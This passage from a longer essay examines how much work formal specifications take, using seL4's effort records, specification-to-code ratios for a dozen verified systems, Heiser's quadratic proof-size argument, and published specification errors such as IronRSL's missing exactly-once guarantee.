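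Commelin, who led the project on Scholze's theorem with Topaz, worried that a definition might, by accident or malice, make the theorem trivial. *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023) reports his concern that a project may have thousands of definitions, leaving readers to infer what it has proved from indirect evidence. The Lean community therefore tested the specification by publishing a folder of examples that show the main definitions behaving as mathematicians would expect.

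### Whether the things people want are like this

Fermat's theorem is the best case for short specifications, but even its one-line statement is sufficient only for people who want to know whether the theorem is true. Many mathematicians also want a proof they can understand and build on, and there is no obvious formula for that, just as there was none for text that looks aligned. Anthropic writes that most of the 13 million lines are not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept, and that a formal proof shouldn't replace an explanation for human readers.

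Most systems have to meet many requirements at once, and the specification has to include every one that the implementer can't be trusted to supply. The requirements that take longest to state therefore account for most of its length. The specification for a payroll program could guarantee memory safety in one page and leave record storage entirely to the implementer, but it would still need all the tax rates.

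So Wayne's side has to show that nearly everything people would miss if it were left out is short to state, or that they can safely leave the rest to the implementer's good faith. Finding some important properties that are short to state isn't enough.

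## What the seL4 kernel cost to specify, build and prove

A kernel is a better test of these views than a theorem, because its full specification must cover many unrelated details that users depend on. The seL4 team recorded how long it took to specify, build and verify their kernel, and how often they had to correct each part.

seL4 runs threads, manages memory and passes messages between programs. It controls access through capabilities, which are tokens that each give a program the right to use one object, such as a page of memory. The team finished the first full proof in July 2009, for a version that runs on ARM processors.

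### Three descriptions of one kernel

The proof connects three descriptions of seL4, all in the language of the proof checker Isabelle. The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does. The executable specification also states how the kernel does it, including every data structure and algorithm. The third description is the kernel's C code, which the team translated into Isabelle's language.

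The abstract specification, the executable specification and the C code describe the kernel's record of capabilities in increasing detail. Programs can derive new capabilities from ones they already hold, and the kernel tracks which came from which so that it can later cancel all the descendants of a capability. In the abstract specification, this record is a tree. In the executable specification, it is a linked list of the tree's entries in a fixed order, and the kernel can determine an entry's depth only by comparing it with another entry. The C code adds the exact layout in memory.

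Operating-system developers wrote a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, and a program translated it into Isabelle to produce the executable specification. The developers could run the prototype on simulated hardware, with real user programs on top, to see whether the design worked. They then rewrote the prototype by hand in C, partly because a Haskell program needs supporting software that is much bigger than seL4 and would have been hard to verify.

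Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone recount in *Experience Report* that the team built the prototype first and wrote the abstract specification only when the design had begun to settle. The verification experts believed that a kernel they had designed themselves would have been "much more elegant, but much more useless".

Let M_A, M_E and M_C be the kernel as the abstract specification, the executable specification and the C code describe it. The team proved two refinement theorems, and a third follows from them:

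M_E refines M_A  
M_C refines M_E  
therefore M_C refines M_A

Each proof works one step at a time. The team defines a relation R between abstract states σ and detailed states s, and shows that it holds at the start. They then show that the abstract description can match every step of the detailed one:

if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

For the record of capabilities, R requires that the list in s encodes the tree in σ. The team had to prove that whenever an operation changes the list, the abstract specification allows the matching change to the tree. They found this one of the hardest parts of the first proof.

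The argument also works only if the kernel starts each step in a sensible state, since a list with a broken link doesn't encode any tree. So the team proved more than 150 invariants, which are conditions that every kernel operation preserves. One invariant is that if an object x refers to an object y, the kernel can find x by starting from y.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group that maintains seL4, says the proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. The proof does not cover the code that starts the kernel or 600 lines of assembly.

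### The length of the specification

*seL4* gives the size of each part and the work that went into it:

| Part | Size in lines | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype | 5,700 | about 2 person-years |
| Executable specification, translated from Haskell | 13,000 | 3 person-months, for the translator |
| C code | 8,700 | 2 person-months |
| First refinement proof | 110,000 | 8 person-years |
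| Second refinement proof | 55,000 | just under 3 person-years |
| General tools and libraries | not listed separately | about 9 person-years |

The abstract specification is 4,900 lines of Isabelle, 56% as long as the C code. The paper calls it one third the size "in the same notation" because the C code takes up 15,000 lines when translated into Isabelle. Comparing them in one language removes the effect of C being more or less compact than Isabelle.

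But this comparison is biased too, because people wrote the specification by hand while a program generated the 15,000 lines, and generated text tends to be wordy. The Haskell prototype more than doubled in length when the team translated it. The abstract specification is 86% as long as the original Haskell, which people also wrote by hand.

The Haskell figure suggests that the specification doesn't leave out very much of the design. It is probably the best guide to this, because Haskell and Isabelle are fairly similar languages. But the Haskell prototype isn't the program that runs, and it lacks the optimisations that made the C code fast.

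The specification is long partly because it gives the exact format of every argument and error code. The team also modelled it on the prototype, which Klein and colleagues think probably made it more concrete. A team that wrote the specification first might have produced a shorter one.

*Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) compares the length of the C code and the abstract specification for each request that a program can make to the kernel, counting only the parts that the request uses. Requests with more C code tended to have longer abstract specifications, with a correlation of 0.92, and the team concludes that "large code will have large specs". Some of this correlation may arise because lines shared by several requests are counted for each one.

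The same study used a standard method to measure how much functionality the user manual described for each request. This measure predicted the length of the abstract specification poorly, with a correlation of only 0.31.

A longer specification also makes the proof take more work. The two refinement proofs total 165,000 lines, about 34 times the length of the abstract specification. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, Heiser argues that proof length depends more on the size of the specification than on the size of the code.

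### Writing the first version

The specification looks much cheaper if one counts hours instead of lines. The prototype and the C code together took about 26 person-months, so the specification ratio in person-months is:

4 / 26 ≈ 0.15

This counts the Haskell prototype as part of building the kernel, because the prototype fixes the kernel's data structures and algorithms, and choosing those is a large part of programming. The prototype also became the executable specification, so one could count it as specification instead. Specification would then have taken 31 person-months, including the translator, and the C code only 2. But the C code went that quickly only because the programmers had the prototype to follow. Using a standard cost model, the team estimated that a kernel of this size would normally take four person-years.

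Still, the prototype made the abstract specification easier to write too. The team produced about 1,200 lines of specification per person-month, but only about 240 lines of Haskell. The Haskell work included design, testing and documentation, and by the time the team wrote the abstract specification, they had already made most of the decisions in building a running kernel. If Brooks is right that people have to build a system before they can specify it, some of the two person-years spent on the prototype should count as work on the specification.

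### What the proofs corrected

The first version of the specification was also far from finished. The first refinement proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. According to *seL4*, about half of these changes concerned faults in the kernel's algorithms or design, though Klein and colleagues' experience report puts the share of genuine faults at less than half. The team made the other changes to simplify the proof, for example by rearranging functions so that the two specifications matched more closely.

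Neither paper reports how many of the faults were in the abstract specification. If half of the 500 changes dealt with faults, at least 50 of those must have been to the abstract specification, because the executable one had only 200 changes in total. The number could be as high as 250.

Many of the faults were simple typos. The faults in the algorithms were mostly missing checks on user input, side effects that broke an invariant in the middle of an operation, or assumptions that were too strong. The team found many of them while the designers and verifiers were discussing how to state a new invariant and whether it would hold, rather than through a failed step in the proof. The verifiers learned to be wary when a designer answered that "this is never done anywhere in the kernel", because they would then have to prove it for the whole kernel.

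The second refinement proof exposed 144 defects in the C code. Student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another type of processor had already exposed 16. None of the 144 involved a wrong algorithm. Most were typos, misreadings of the executable specification, or places where a programmer had forgotten to update the code after the specification changed. For example, the hardware reports 0xFF when no interrupt is active. Most of the code checked for this correctly, but one line checked for a null value instead. Many of these mistakes could still have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

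The C code had no deep defects because the programmers followed a detailed design that the first proof had checked. The deep defects were in the two specifications, where the team had made the difficult decisions.

The second proof led to further changes in the specifications. Of these, 44 made the proof easier, and 34 added limits that the C code imposed, such as the largest allowed value for one kind of identifier. Users needed to know about these limits, so leaving them out was a specification error.

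### How much of the proof counts as specification

Since the first refinement proof corrected the specification, one could charge all of its 8 person-years, or 96 person-months, to specification. The ratio is then:

(4 + 96) / 26 ≈ 3.8

On this count, specifying the kernel took almost four times as much work as building it, which is about 25 times the first ratio.

This is too high, because most of the work had other purposes. The team spent about 80% of the effort in the first refinement on invariants. Many of these concern details that the abstract specification doesn't mention, such as whether the links in a list point back to the right entries. Someone who only wanted a good specification would have no reason to prove them. Counting only the remaining 20% as specification work lowers the ratio to (4 + 19) / 26, or about 0.9. But this probably leaves out too much, because the team found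 many of the faults while discussing invariants.

The first proof also exposed a flaw in the kernel's design, a missing check in the prototype. Finding and fixing it was part of building a kernel that works. Other teams do this work through testing or after users complain. Some of the 96 person-months should therefore count as building, which would lower the ratio further.

This was the first project of its kind, and the team expected that verifying a similar kernel with the same methods would take 6 person-years instead of 11. If the first refinement still made up the same share of the total, it would take about 52 person-months, and the high ratio would fall from 3.8 to about 2.2.

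So the true ratio for seL4 is somewhere between 0.15 and 3.8. The records don't allow a much narrower estimate, because they show how long each proof took but not how much of that time went into correcting the specification. It is fairly clear that drafting the specification took much less work than building the kernel. Making the draft agree with a working design took much longer than writing it, and may have taken as long as building the kernel.

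Even this agreement doesn't mean the specification was what people wanted. A refinement proof can reveal differences between two descriptions, but not a mistake that appears in both. This was a risk for seL4 because the team modelled the abstract specification on the prototype. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) acknowledge that no proof can fully establish that a team has built the right system, because people's idea of the right system isn't formal.

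### The cost of changing a specification

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues estimated that it took about 23 person-months to remove open choices from the abstract specification for the proof that the kernel keeps secrets. Klein and colleagues later reviewed each contributor's work week by week and arrived at 18.5 person-months. This figure includes repairing the earlier proofs to fit the new specification, but it is still more than four times the effort of writing the original specification.

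Adding these 18.5 person-months to the original 4 brings the total to about 0.87 times the effort of building the kernel, without counting any of the original proof as specification work. This total isn't a pure measure of specification work either, since it includes repairs to the proofs. But a team that wants to keep its proofs valid has to make such repairs each time it changes what the system should do.

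The effort needed to update the kernel and its proof depends on the change. The team once added a request that combined a short sequence of existing ones. Designing and implementing it took a day, and adjusting the proof took less than a week. Adding interrupts and full memory management took several person-months, but verifying the kernel again took one and a half to two person-years.

The size of a change was a poor guide to the effort it took. Adding a new kind of capability, which lets a program reply once to a message and then disappears, affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and it now had to do so while passing messages. Several invariants turned out to be false, so the team had to replace them and prove the new versions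 for the whole kernel.

This is a problem for anyone who expects to learn what they want by trying out different versions. The seL4 team avoided much of it by experimenting in Haskell before they started the proofs. The proofs also saved them the work of fixing bugs in the verified code.

### More abstract specifications of the same kernel

A more abstract specification can take more work to write than a more detailed one. The seL4 team wrote another specification of the kernel in capDL, a language for describing which programs hold which capabilities. It leaves out so much detail that it doesn't describe everything the kernel does. Klein and colleagues report that it took 7.2 person-months, compared with 4 for the original abstract specification. Proving that the two agree took another 17.2 person-months.

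The comparison is rough because the team tracked the capDL hours carefully, while the figure of 4 person-months is only an estimate. The capDL work also took place in a different phase of the project and had three main contributors. But the team had to decide what to leave out while keeping the rest true of the kernel, and that takes work.

Line counts are otherwise a reasonable guide to effort in this project. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) examined three specifications and six proofs connected with seL4 in *Productivity for proof engineering*. They found a strong linear relationship between the number of lines and the person-weeks they took, with line counts explaining about 91% of the variation in effort. The abstract specification fits this pattern, since it was written at 1,200 lines per person-month and the first refinement proof at about 1,150.

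But with only nine cases, a few large proofs can produce a strong relationship. The study covers a single group that used one proof checker. It measures only the finished text, not how long people thought about a definition before writing it down or how many versions they threw away.

The team had more success specifying single security properties. Integrity, for example, means that a program can't change anything it has no permission to change. To state this formally, the team labeled each program and object, wrote a policy listing the rights each label has over the others, and required that the policy allow every change. Stating and proving integrity, together with a related property that stops programs from gaining extra rights, took only 7.4 person-months.

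That took little effort because the team could prove both properties about the abstract specification, and the refinement proofs then carried them over to the C code. Klein and colleagues estimate that working on the code directly would have taken about ten times as much effort. This approach was possible only because the team had already written a full functional specification and completed its proof.

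These proofs also give some assurance that the functional specification describes a kernel people would want, since a rule about permissions is easier to understand than 4,900 lines of detail. When the team later set out to prove that the kernel prevents information from leaking between programs, they found many ways it could leak, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The leaks came from features such as the way the kernel deletes objects and delivers interrupts. The code followed the specification exactly, so the leaks weren't coding defects. The team changed the scheduler and dealt with the other leaks by requiring users to configure the kernel to prevent them. Those requirements became assumptions of the proof.

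## Specification ratios in other verified projects

seL4's abstract specification is a little over half as long as its code, but one kernel from one research group could easily be unusual. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, Heiser gives figures for six verified systems, including seL4. Their specification ratios, in lines, run from 0.22 to 1.2, with a median of 0.5.

The table below starts with those six and adds six more. One is IronFleet, a Microsoft Research project that verified two distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers at once. The SymCrypt figures are from Ho and colleagues. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may do what in an application. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30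 systems, including CoCon, which manages submissions to academic conferences, and the emergency software of a Dutch road tunnel. The last row is ShardStore, which stores data for Amazon's S3 service. The figure for its size comes from the presentation *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key value Storage Node*.

| Project | What the specification covers | Specification (lines) | Code (lines) | Ratio | Proof (lines) | Published effort |
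|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | all behaviour visible to programs | 4,900 | 8,500 | 0.58 | 165,000 | 11 person-years for the proof |
| CertiKOS, a kernel | functional behaviour and security | 1,400 | 6,500 | 0.22 | 95,000 | 2 person-years |
| SeKVM | core of a hypervisor, which runs virtual machines | 1,700 | 3,800 | 0.45 | 24,000 | – |
| Ironclad | what a remote user can observe of some server apps | 3,500 | 7,000 | 0.50 | 33,000 | 3 person-years |
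| Unnamed Rust system, smaller | – | 600 | 500 | 1.2 | 5,000 | – |
| Unnamed Rust system, larger | – | 2,300 | 4,600 | 0.50 | 11,000 | – |
| IronFleet | results and eventual progress of two distributed systems | 1,400 | 5,114 | 0.27 | 39,253 | 3.7 person-years |
| SymCrypt | results that cryptographic standards require | 2,827 | 16,680 | 0.17 | 124,777 | – |
| Cedar | decisions on requests, and checks on policies | 1,673 | 15,693 | 0.11 | 5,714, about the model only | – |
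| CoCon | actions of the system's core | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0.67 | 10,000 | 3 person-months for verification |
| Dutch tunnel | operating states and emergencies | 700 | 4,662 | 0.15 | – | 2 weeks for the model |
| ShardStore | stored values after each operation | about 1% of the code | 45,000 | 0.01 | none | – |

### What counts as the specification

The low ratios depend heavily on what people count. One of IronFleet's two systems, IronRSL, keeps copies of a service on several machines so that it survives if some fail. Its high-level specification has 85 lines, and its code has 2,941. The other, IronKV, stores values under keys and has 34 lines of high-level specification and 1,340 of code. Both ratios of specification to code are about 0.03.

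The table gives 0.27 because IronFleet's full specification has 1,400 lines. Of these, 591 describe the interface to the network and the machine, five times as many as the two high-level specifications together. Another 208 define a logic for statements about what eventually happens, and 265 support the proofs that the systems keep making progress. The proof is only meaningful if all of these lines are correct, so 0.27 is the better measure of the whole job, though 0.03 is a better guide to how long it takes to say what users want.

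The specification is short here because users want several computers to behave like one, and one is easy to describe. ShardStore's specification is also simpler than its implementation. The system keeps data in a tree with several levels, but the specification is an ordinary hash map, a table of keys and values with the same interface. Engineers write this model in Rust and keep it beside the production code, so that they can maintain it without experts in formal methods. The figure of 1% is from sysdesign-wiki's *Executable specification*, a second-hand summary of an Amazon engineer's account, so it is only a rough guide. The model doesn't cover crash recovery, because a hash map in memory has nothing to recover, so the team checks separately what survives a crash. It uses automated tests instead of proofs and accepts that they give weaker guarantees.

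SymCrypt has at least three defensible ratios. The 2,827 lines in the table contain only the Lean version of the standards and the assumptions about processor instructions. The team wrote another 15,194 lines of properties, proofs, definitions and tests, partly to check this core, and including them raises the ratio to 1.08. The published standards are 25,729 lines of text, 1.54 times the length of the Rust code. None of these figures includes the theorems attached to the public functions, which people also have to read.

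The core ratio also varies within SymCrypt. It is 0.06 for the encryption algorithm AES and 0.53 for HMAC and HKDF, which authenticate messages and derive keys. This is probably because the AES code contains fast versions for different processors, and one short specification covers them all. Optimisation makes code longer without changing what users want from it, so heavily optimised software tends to have a low ratio.

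Cedar's specification is a simpler program, written in Lean, that does the same job as the Rust implementation. Its central rule takes only a few lines: allow a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. The Rust version is longer because it includes optimisations and helpful error messages. It also includes a 4,114-line parser that the team didn't model, and leaving out the parser raises the ratio from 0.11 to 0.14. Disselkoen and colleagues prove properties of the Lean model, such as that a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy. They don't prove that the Rust matches the model, but test it by running both on millions of random inputs and comparing the answers, so Cedar's small proof is not comparable with seL4's.

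It is unclear which text in CoCon is the specification. Its developers described the system's core in 2,000 lines of Isabelle, which a program translated into 3,000 lines of Scala. The ratio of 0.67 mostly reflects how wordy the translation is. One could equally treat the Isabelle text as the program and the confidentiality properties as the specification. These properties state that, unless a certain event happens, a given user can learn nothing about certain secrets beyond a stated limit.

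A specification can also be short because it rules out only one kind of error. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build checkers for the answers of automatic solvers. People review 2,546 lines of Isabelle specification, while the agents wrote nearly 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. That total mixes code with proof, so the ratio isn't comparable to those in the table. The specification requires that if a checker accepts a proof that a formula has no solution, the formula has none. A checker that rejected every proof would also meet this requirement. Philipp accepts this because a wrong rejection only makes the checker less useful, while a wrong acceptance could hide a security hole.

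### Hours in industrial projects

Few industrial projects publish separate hours for each phase, which could show how long specification takes outside research groups. A survey by Huang and colleagues lists a ratio of specification to implementation for many systems, but the ratios seem to measure different things. It lists 100 for seL4, compared with 0.58 from Heiser's figures, and 17 for a version of CertiKOS with 6,500 lines of code, compared with 0.22 from Heiser's. CertiKOS has about 15 lines of proof per line of code, so the 17 may include proofs.

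This makes the survey's other ratios hard to use. CompCert, the verified C compiler, has a ratio of 1. SHOLIS, which helps naval ships operate helicopters safely, has 3.07, and the British air-traffic system iFACTS has 0.3. SHOLIS and iFACTS both use SPARK, a programming language based on Ada and designed for verification. The tenfold difference between them could come from the systems or from the counting. SHOLIS took 19 person-years for 27,000 lines and iFACTS took more than 50 for 250,000, but these totals don't separate specification from the rest of the work.

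The most useful figure on hours comes from the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport near Paris. Its developers used the B method, which was also used for the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro. In this method, developers write an abstract model of the software, refine it in small steps into a concrete model, and translate the result into ordinary code. Each step comes with a proof. At Roissy, the abstract model took about twice as much effort as the concrete one. The proofs about the abstract model were long and hard to reuse, while those about the concrete model followed repeated patterns.

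If the abstract model counts as the specification and the concrete one as the program, specifying the shuttle's software took twice as much work as building it. That ratio of 2 is within the range of 0.15 to 3.8 for seL4. But the work on the abstract model includes proofs as well as writing, as the high estimates for seL4 do. It may also leave out some of the work of deciding what the shuttle should do, since the team started from requirements in ordinary language and compared the model with them by hand.

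Written requirements also reduced the work on the Dutch tunnel. A PhD student needed only two weeks to model and analyse the software. By then, the company that built it had worked with domain experts through a long design phase and written out the intended behaviour in pseudocode. The two weeks measure the translation of a specification into formal language. (The survey's main table lists 8 person-years for the same project, perhaps for the research as a whole.)

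At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, engineers spent 250 person-years analysing about 150,000 lines of software that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. Most of that effort went into turning two levels of written specification into mathematical conditions for each procedure and checking the code against those conditions. The published figure combines these two tasks, so it doesn't show which was harder.

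### Heiser's objection to ratios

Heiser published the six systems' figures to explain why people shouldn't compare such systems by ratios such as lines of proof per line of code. Heiser's main objection is that the specifications differ in how much they require. As with sorting, a more complete specification needs a longer proof even when the code stays the same. A research paper had compared the systems by this ratio. seL4 had the highest, at 20, and the larger Rust system had 7.5, which seemed to show that verification had become much more efficient. The paper's figures were also unreliable, since Heiser's updated ones put the Rust system at 2.3.

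In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), proving that a 50-line Rust program correctly rearranges a matrix took 366 lines. Proving that a certain shift in the input to a 55-line program leaves its answer unchanged took 1,167 lines. The second proof was longer mainly because it had to compare two runs of the program through six loops.

The same objection applies to the specification ratio, which is 0.22 for CertiKOS and 0.58 for seL4. The CertiKOS specification may be written more concisely, it may require less of the kernel, or the code may use more lines to do the same thing. Line counts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Comparing the two projects would require reading both specifications and listing what each one allows.

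Specification length followed code length closely across the requests that programs can make to seL4, but one team specified all of them at the same level of detail. The relationship is looser between projects. SeKVM and Cedar each have about 1,700 lines of specification, but Cedar has four times as much code.

### Why longer specifications need much longer proofs

Heiser also thinks it is a mistake to divide proof length by specification length, because the relationship isn't linear. Matichuk and colleagues (2015) studied this in four parts of the seL4 proofs and two other Isabelle projects. They measured the size of each lemma's statement by counting the distinct definitions in it, and compared this with the number of lines in its proof. Let s be the size of the statement and P the length of the proof. Within each project, they found roughly

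P ≈ c × s²

where c is a constant that varies widely between projects. Doubling the size of a statement therefore makes its proof about four times as long. Heiser finds this intuitive. To prove that a piece of code preserves some condition, one has to consider all the data that could affect it and all the other code that could change that data. A bigger system has more of both.

The pattern is clear only after excluding definitions that the proof never used. The researchers made this correction because people often state lemmas in more detail than they need. According to Klein and colleagues, a later study applied the same method to about 200 entries in an archive of Isabelle proofs and found a good fit in only about 50, with proofs about software fitting best.

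Heiser extends this result from single lemmas to whole systems, which nobody has tested properly. The six systems allow a rough check. If the law holds, dividing the length of the proof by the square of the length of the specification should give similar numbers for similar methods. With both lengths in thousands of lines, the results are:

| System | Proof ÷ specification² | Method |
|---|---|---|
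| seL4 | 6.9 | people guide each proof |
| SeKVM | 8.3 | people guide each proof |
| CertiKOS | 48 | people guide each proof |
| Ironclad | 2.7 | mostly automatic |
| Larger Rust system | 2.1 | mostly automatic |
| Smaller Rust system | 14 | mostly automatic |

seL4 and SeKVM are close together, and so are Ironclad and the larger Rust system. Comparing the two pairs suggests that automation shortens proofs by a factor of about three. (Heiser gets five, from lines drawn on a graph.) The other two systems don't fit. Heiser suspects that the smaller Rust system is too small for the squared term to dominate, but has no explanation for CertiKOS. Six systems, two of them exceptions, are weak support for a law.

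The proofs in *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of proof tasks from real Rust systems, are much shorter than the squared law predicts. Its tasks average 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 to 25 in earlier collections of small problems. The specifications are at least 20 times as long, so the law predicts proofs at least 400 times as long. But the proofs average 54 lines, compared with 4 to 29 in the earlier collections. This is probably because each task requires only one part of a system's proof, but its specification count includes the definitions of everything around that part. Most of those definitions may not matter to the proof, which is the same problem that Matichuk and colleagues had to correct for.

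If the law holds even roughly, halving a specification would remove about three quarters of the proof, so teams have a strong reason to keep specifications short. They can do this by describing the same behaviour more simply or by leaving out requirements. The ratios in the table may be low partly because the teams that wrote these specifications also had to produce the proofs.

### Dividing a system into modules

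A team can also reduce the proof by dividing the system into modules and verifying each one separately. Heiser gives a simple calculation. Suppose the specification has length S and the proof costs V = c × S². Divide the system into k modules, each with a specification of length S/k. The proof for one module then costs

c × (S/k)² = V/k²

and the proofs for all k modules cost

k × V/k² = V/k

By a calculation Heiser calls "vastly over-simplified", splitting the system into five modules would reduce the cost to a fifth. The modules' specifications will almost certainly be longer in total than the original specification, and somebody has to prove that the modules together do what the whole system should.

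The calculation can include the first of these problems. Let f × S be the total length of the modules' specifications, so that f is greater than 1. Each module's specification has length f × S/k, and the proofs cost

k × c × (f × S/k)² = f² × V/k

With five modules and f = 1.5, the proofs take 45% of V. With f = √5, or about 2.2, using modules no longer saves any proof work. The team also still needs the original specification, because users care about the whole system, so with f = 1.5 it writes two and a half times as much specification as it would without modules. Modules reduce proof work partly by adding specification work, which makes specification a larger share of the total.

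A little evidence suggests that modular design reduces verification effort. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), an earlier post on Heiser's blog microkerneldude, compares seL4 with BilbyFS, a more modular file system designed by the same group. Verification took 1.4 person-years per thousand lines of code for seL4 and 0.6 for BilbyFS. But the BilbyFS group also used a programming language designed to make proofs easier, so modularity can't explain the whole difference. The group had also verified only two operations, totaling 500 lines of code, and if effort grows with the square of size, any small piece will take less effort per line.

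Heiser doubts that dividing seL4 into modules would have saved much work. A microkernel is meant to contain only what can't run outside it, and almost every part of seL4 depends on the others. That is why so much of the proof dealt with conditions on the whole kernel.

### Which systems get into the table

These line counts cover only systems that people succeeded in specifying. Huang and colleagues included only formally verified systems that were in use or at least publicly available. They started with 65 candidates that seemed relevant and kept a little over 30. A team that gave up because it couldn't agree on a specification would not have been included.

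Most of the systems in the survey are compilers, libraries, operating systems, or control software for transport and aircraft. Many have the clean boundaries and stable purposes that Dodds looks for in a specifiable system. Even within transport, the Roissy developers recommend their method only for software that mainly uses discrete logic, such as checking whether a section of track is occupied, and not for continuous calculations.

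The survey includes a web browser, Quark, although browsers are Dodds's example of something nobody knows how to specify. Quark has a small kernel that controls access to files, the network and other resources. Its developers proved security properties of this kernel and put the rest of the browser, about a million lines, in sandboxes that can communicate only with the kernel. They didn't have to specify how to display a web page, so Quark doesn't give a specification ratio for browsers.

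The choice of which systems to verify may make the ratios too low or too high for ordinary software, and it is hard to say which. Verification teams prefer systems with clean mathematical descriptions, which probably have shorter specifications than most. But they also prefer small systems, because proofs take a lot of work, and a small kernel has little routine code to bring the ratio down. Business software has more routine code, but it also has more arbitrary rules, such as tax rates, that a specification would have to repeat. So the median of 0.5 is not a good estimate for a payroll program. A PDF reader has no ratio to estimate, because nobody has agreed on its specification.

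## Errors found in specifications and how they were found

The length of a specification and the hours spent on it don't show whether it is right. IronRSL, the IronFleet system that keeps copies of a service on several machines, has a high-level specification of only 85 lines, but outside researchers found that the specification left out something they considered essential.

Most published specification errors are of five kinds. The specification leaves out a property that people wanted, contains a check that is always true, depends on a false assumption about the environment, covers too small a part of the system, or uses a term that readers understand differently. These kinds overlap, and people sometimes disagree about whether a case is an error.

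### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronRSL, Verdi's server and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Verdi's server, like IronRSL, makes several machines agree on the order of clients' commands, and it uses a protocol called Raft. Chapar stores values under keys and is meant to provide causal consistency, which means that a client who can see an effect can also see its cause. All three were research prototypes.

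The researchers read the code and the specifications, and guessed where something might be missing. They also ran the systems on a simulated bad network and disk, which duplicated packets and interrupted writes. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They spent more than eight months searching for bugs in the protocols in particular. This is what they found:

| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
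|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Unverified code that joins the system to its network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is empty, which is impressive because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. The researchers also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems that companies use widely. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The totals aren't comparable, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users to report problems.

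Nine of the 11 bugs in the joining code, which usually has only a few hundred lines, made servers crash or stop responding. IronFleet had no bugs in this code and had the least unverified code of the three systems. For example, its developers proved that every message fits into a network packet, although they had to limit the size of the stored data to do so. By contrast, a Verdi server could crash after being offline for about 200 requests, because the message meant to bring it up to date was too big for its buffer.

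Much of IronFleet's specification describes the network and the machine. The result is what one would expect if this prevented bugs, but three systems are too few to show that it did.

The worst tool bug was in NuBuild, the program that ran IronFleet's verifier on each file. If the underlying prover crashed, the verifier printed two messages, but NuBuild read only the first and reported that the file had passed. The IronFleet package also contained incompatible libraries that made the prover crash, so a programmer could have "verified" a program that asserts a falsehood. The researchers found no bugs in the core of any verifier, but they didn't set out to find any there.

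Fonseca and colleagues think redundancy explains the lack of protocol bugs. A verified component can violate its intended behaviour only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a gap that lets that mistake through. This protection is weaker if one misunderstanding causes both the mistake and the gap, which is most likely when the same people write the code and the specification.

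### A property left out

IronRSL's specification had a gap concerning repeated requests, but its code had no matching mistake. Suppose a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter. The server does so, but the network loses the reply. The client can't tell whether the request arrived, so it sends it again. If the server treats this as a new request, the counter goes up by 2.

Servers usually avoid this by numbering each client's requests and ignoring any number they have already handled, a guarantee called "exactly-once" execution. IronRSL's code provided this guarantee, but its specification didn't require it. The researchers demonstrated the gap by changing seven lines of code to disable duplicate detection, and the program still passed verification.

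This gap would not have caused the original program to return a wrong answer. But if a programmer had later broken the duplicate detection by accident, the verifier would not have reported the error. And anyone who concluded from the theorem that IronRSL was safe for counting money would have been relying on something nobody had proved.

Engineers also leave out requirements when they don't use proofs. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, including 87 safety-related errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that made the mistake likely.

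Most of the faults inside the software came from people failing to recognise or understand a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this type involved a missing requirement. Often the program lacked a check that its input was reasonable. Errors that didn't affect safety were more likely to come from the design phase.

Lutz recommended using formal specifications alongside ordinary language. This would probably help with vague requirements, since imprecise or unsystematic specifications were more than twice as likely to be associated with the safety-related faults. It would help less with missing requirements, because although writing a requirement formally can prompt someone to ask about a related case, a team can also formalize an incomplete document and leave the same gaps.

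The problem has continued since the 1990s. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) attributes 40% of the software errors in major spaceflight incidents to missing code. This category includes missing requirements and unanticipated situations, but the report doesn't give a separate figure for specifications. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that engineers continue to discover requirements for spacecraft after deployment. This supports Brooks's view that people can't finish a specification before they build the system, even in a field that takes specifications very seriously.

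### A term that readers take differently

IronFleet's developers confirmed that their specification didn't guarantee exactly-once execution, but they didn't consider this a bug. They had known about it and had never meant to provide that guarantee. They pointed out that the application running on IronRSL could remove duplicates itself. In response to the report, they added a code comment to make the limit clear.

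The disagreement was about the meaning of "linearizability", the guarantee that IronRSL is supposed to give. Roughly, it means that every request appears to take effect at a single moment between when the client sends it and when the client gets the reply. Fonseca and colleagues thought this included exactly-once execution, and the developers didn't. In effect, they disagreed about whether a request that a client sends twice is one request or two, and if it is two, a counter that goes up by 2 is correct.

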